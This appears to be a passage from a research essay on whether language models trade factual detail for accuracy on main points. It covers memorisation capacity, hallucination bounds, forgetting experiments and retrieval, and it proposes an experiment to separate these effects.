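The coarser answers sometimes lost the main point. LFM2.5 originally credited Voltaire's poem *Henriade* to Jean Racine, and after training it said only "a French author". On question types that were not in the training set, Gemma's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 36.2%. But under a rule that ranks a refusal above a wrong answer, its original answers won more often than its answers after training. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the original answers won, the original model had declined to answer and the trained model had answered wrongly.

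Training can also make answers more specific. *InFact* (2025) trains models to give the most informative answer that is still correct. Developers can therefore adjust specificity, much like length, without necessarily changing which facts a model has learned.

### Whether details crowd out the main point

Knowing fewer details could leave a model more room for main points if the two competed for the same space. To measure that space, researchers train models on random data, which the models can only memorise. *Local Redundancy* (2026) cites a capacity of 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in a model) for large GPT-style models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in its transformers and found that capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) uses facts in the form "Paris,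 capital of, France" and looks for the smallest model that can learn a whole set perfectly.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model's room for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its number of parameters, partly because structured knowledge crowds them out. By comparison, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits in total. One birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so that would be enough for nearly 1.9 billion birthdays if the model stored nothing else, not even whose birthdays they were.

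Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, turn this competition into a formula. They divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts: general rules, individual facts that the rules do not predict, and traces of which examples it happened to see. Let *C* be an upper limit on the total, *C*_rules the minimum that the rules need and *C*_sample the minimum that goes to those traces. If the model accepts all *n* true individual facts, and true facts are rare among plausible claims, then:

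share of false claims it accepts ≥ exp(−(*C* − *C*_rules − *C*_sample) / *n*)

Suppose *C* is 5,000 units, *n* is 1,000 and there are no traces of particular examples. The model must then accept at least 1.8% of false claims if the rules take up 1,000 units, and at least 13.5% if they take up 3,000.

The researchers tested the idea by training models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, each made of three symbols representing two entities and the relation between them. Each rule combined two facts into a third, much as "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol" imply that Carol is Alice's grandmother. For a fixed model size and number of training facts, adding rules led the model to accept more false individual facts, though this effect was smaller in larger models.

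This is evidence that learning rules can make a model worse at details, but not that knowing fewer details would make it better at rules, which the trade-off requires. Rules are also different from main points. Someone's birthday is an arbitrary fact, but it may be the whole answer to a question. Most biographies treat age at death as a detail, even though it follows by a rule from two dates.

Experiments on forgetting come closer to removing detail while keeping the main point. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed some attention heads, the parts of a model that use information from earlier text, while checking that the model still predicted ordinary text well. The models reproduced fewer training passages word for word, and on one set of Wikipedia articles they predicted text as well as before or better. Removing heads at random could erase as many memorized passages, but it made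 prediction much worse. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, rose from 10 to 147.

This is more encouraging than earlier attempts to make Pythia models forget passages, which damaged their other abilities. But wording differs from factual detail, and a model that predicts text well may still answer questions incorrectly.

### Adding facts and looking them up

The opposite approach is to teach a model more facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) did this by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. For an adapter of a given size, adding more unrelated facts caused more errors on those facts. An adapter could hold more facts before errors increased if it was larger or if the facts had a common structure.

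Chen and colleagues cite several studies, including *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, as evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also increase hallucination. A plausible reason is that a model rewarded for stating things it does not know learns to do so on other topics too. The experiments on biographies and coarser dates therefore used training examples built mainly from the models' own answers.

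A model could avoid the problem by searching for the details and supplying the main point itself. Xu and colleagues argue for this approach but do not test it. *The Cost of Compression* adds that retrieval moves the difficulty from remembering facts to finding and checking them.

The available evidence does not support such a clear division, because a model can retrieve the right page and still make a gist error. Models with search answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly, so they can find details. But when Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a document to answer from, the document did not support 16% of its claims before training and 7% after. The legal research tools tested in 2024 also found real cases but sometimes got the court's decision wrong.

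### An experiment that would separate the trades

A search found no studies that measured gist accuracy and detail accuracy separately before and after training. The experiment with coarser dates comes closest, but a year is the main point of an answer only if the question is about when something happened.

A direct test could start with about 1,000 questions like the one about ibuprofen. For each, the researchers would state the user's purpose, fix the main point in advance and list several details with exact and coarser correct values. They would then continue training four copies of one model:

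- one on ordinary texts about the topics;
- one on the same texts with coarser details and, in the space saved, more explanation of the main points;
- one on texts with both the exact details and the extra explanation;
- one on the ordinary texts, followed by a reward for leaving doubtful details out of answers.

Each copy would write full answers and then respond to direct questions about the main point and every detail, with instructions to guess if unsure. The direct questions separate what a model knows from what it chooses to say. The results should differ as follows:

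| Effect of training | Details in full answers | Details when asked directly | Main point when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| States fewer details | Fewer | No change | No change |
| States coarser details | Less precise | No change | No change |
| Knows fewer details but grasps the main point better | Fewer or less precise | Worse | Better |

The copy with both exact details and extra explanation is essential for comparison. If it improved on the main points as much as the copy with coarser details, the improvement would be due to the explanation, and giving up details would have added nothing.

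To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in gist accuracy from 80% to 85%, the researchers would need about 900 answers per copy, or usually fewer if every copy answered the same questions. They should repeat each training run several times, since results can vary by chance from run to run. They could also repeat the whole test with search switched on. If the copy that gave fewer correct details without search could now find them, and was still more accurate on the main points, the gain in accuracy would be worth the loss of detail.
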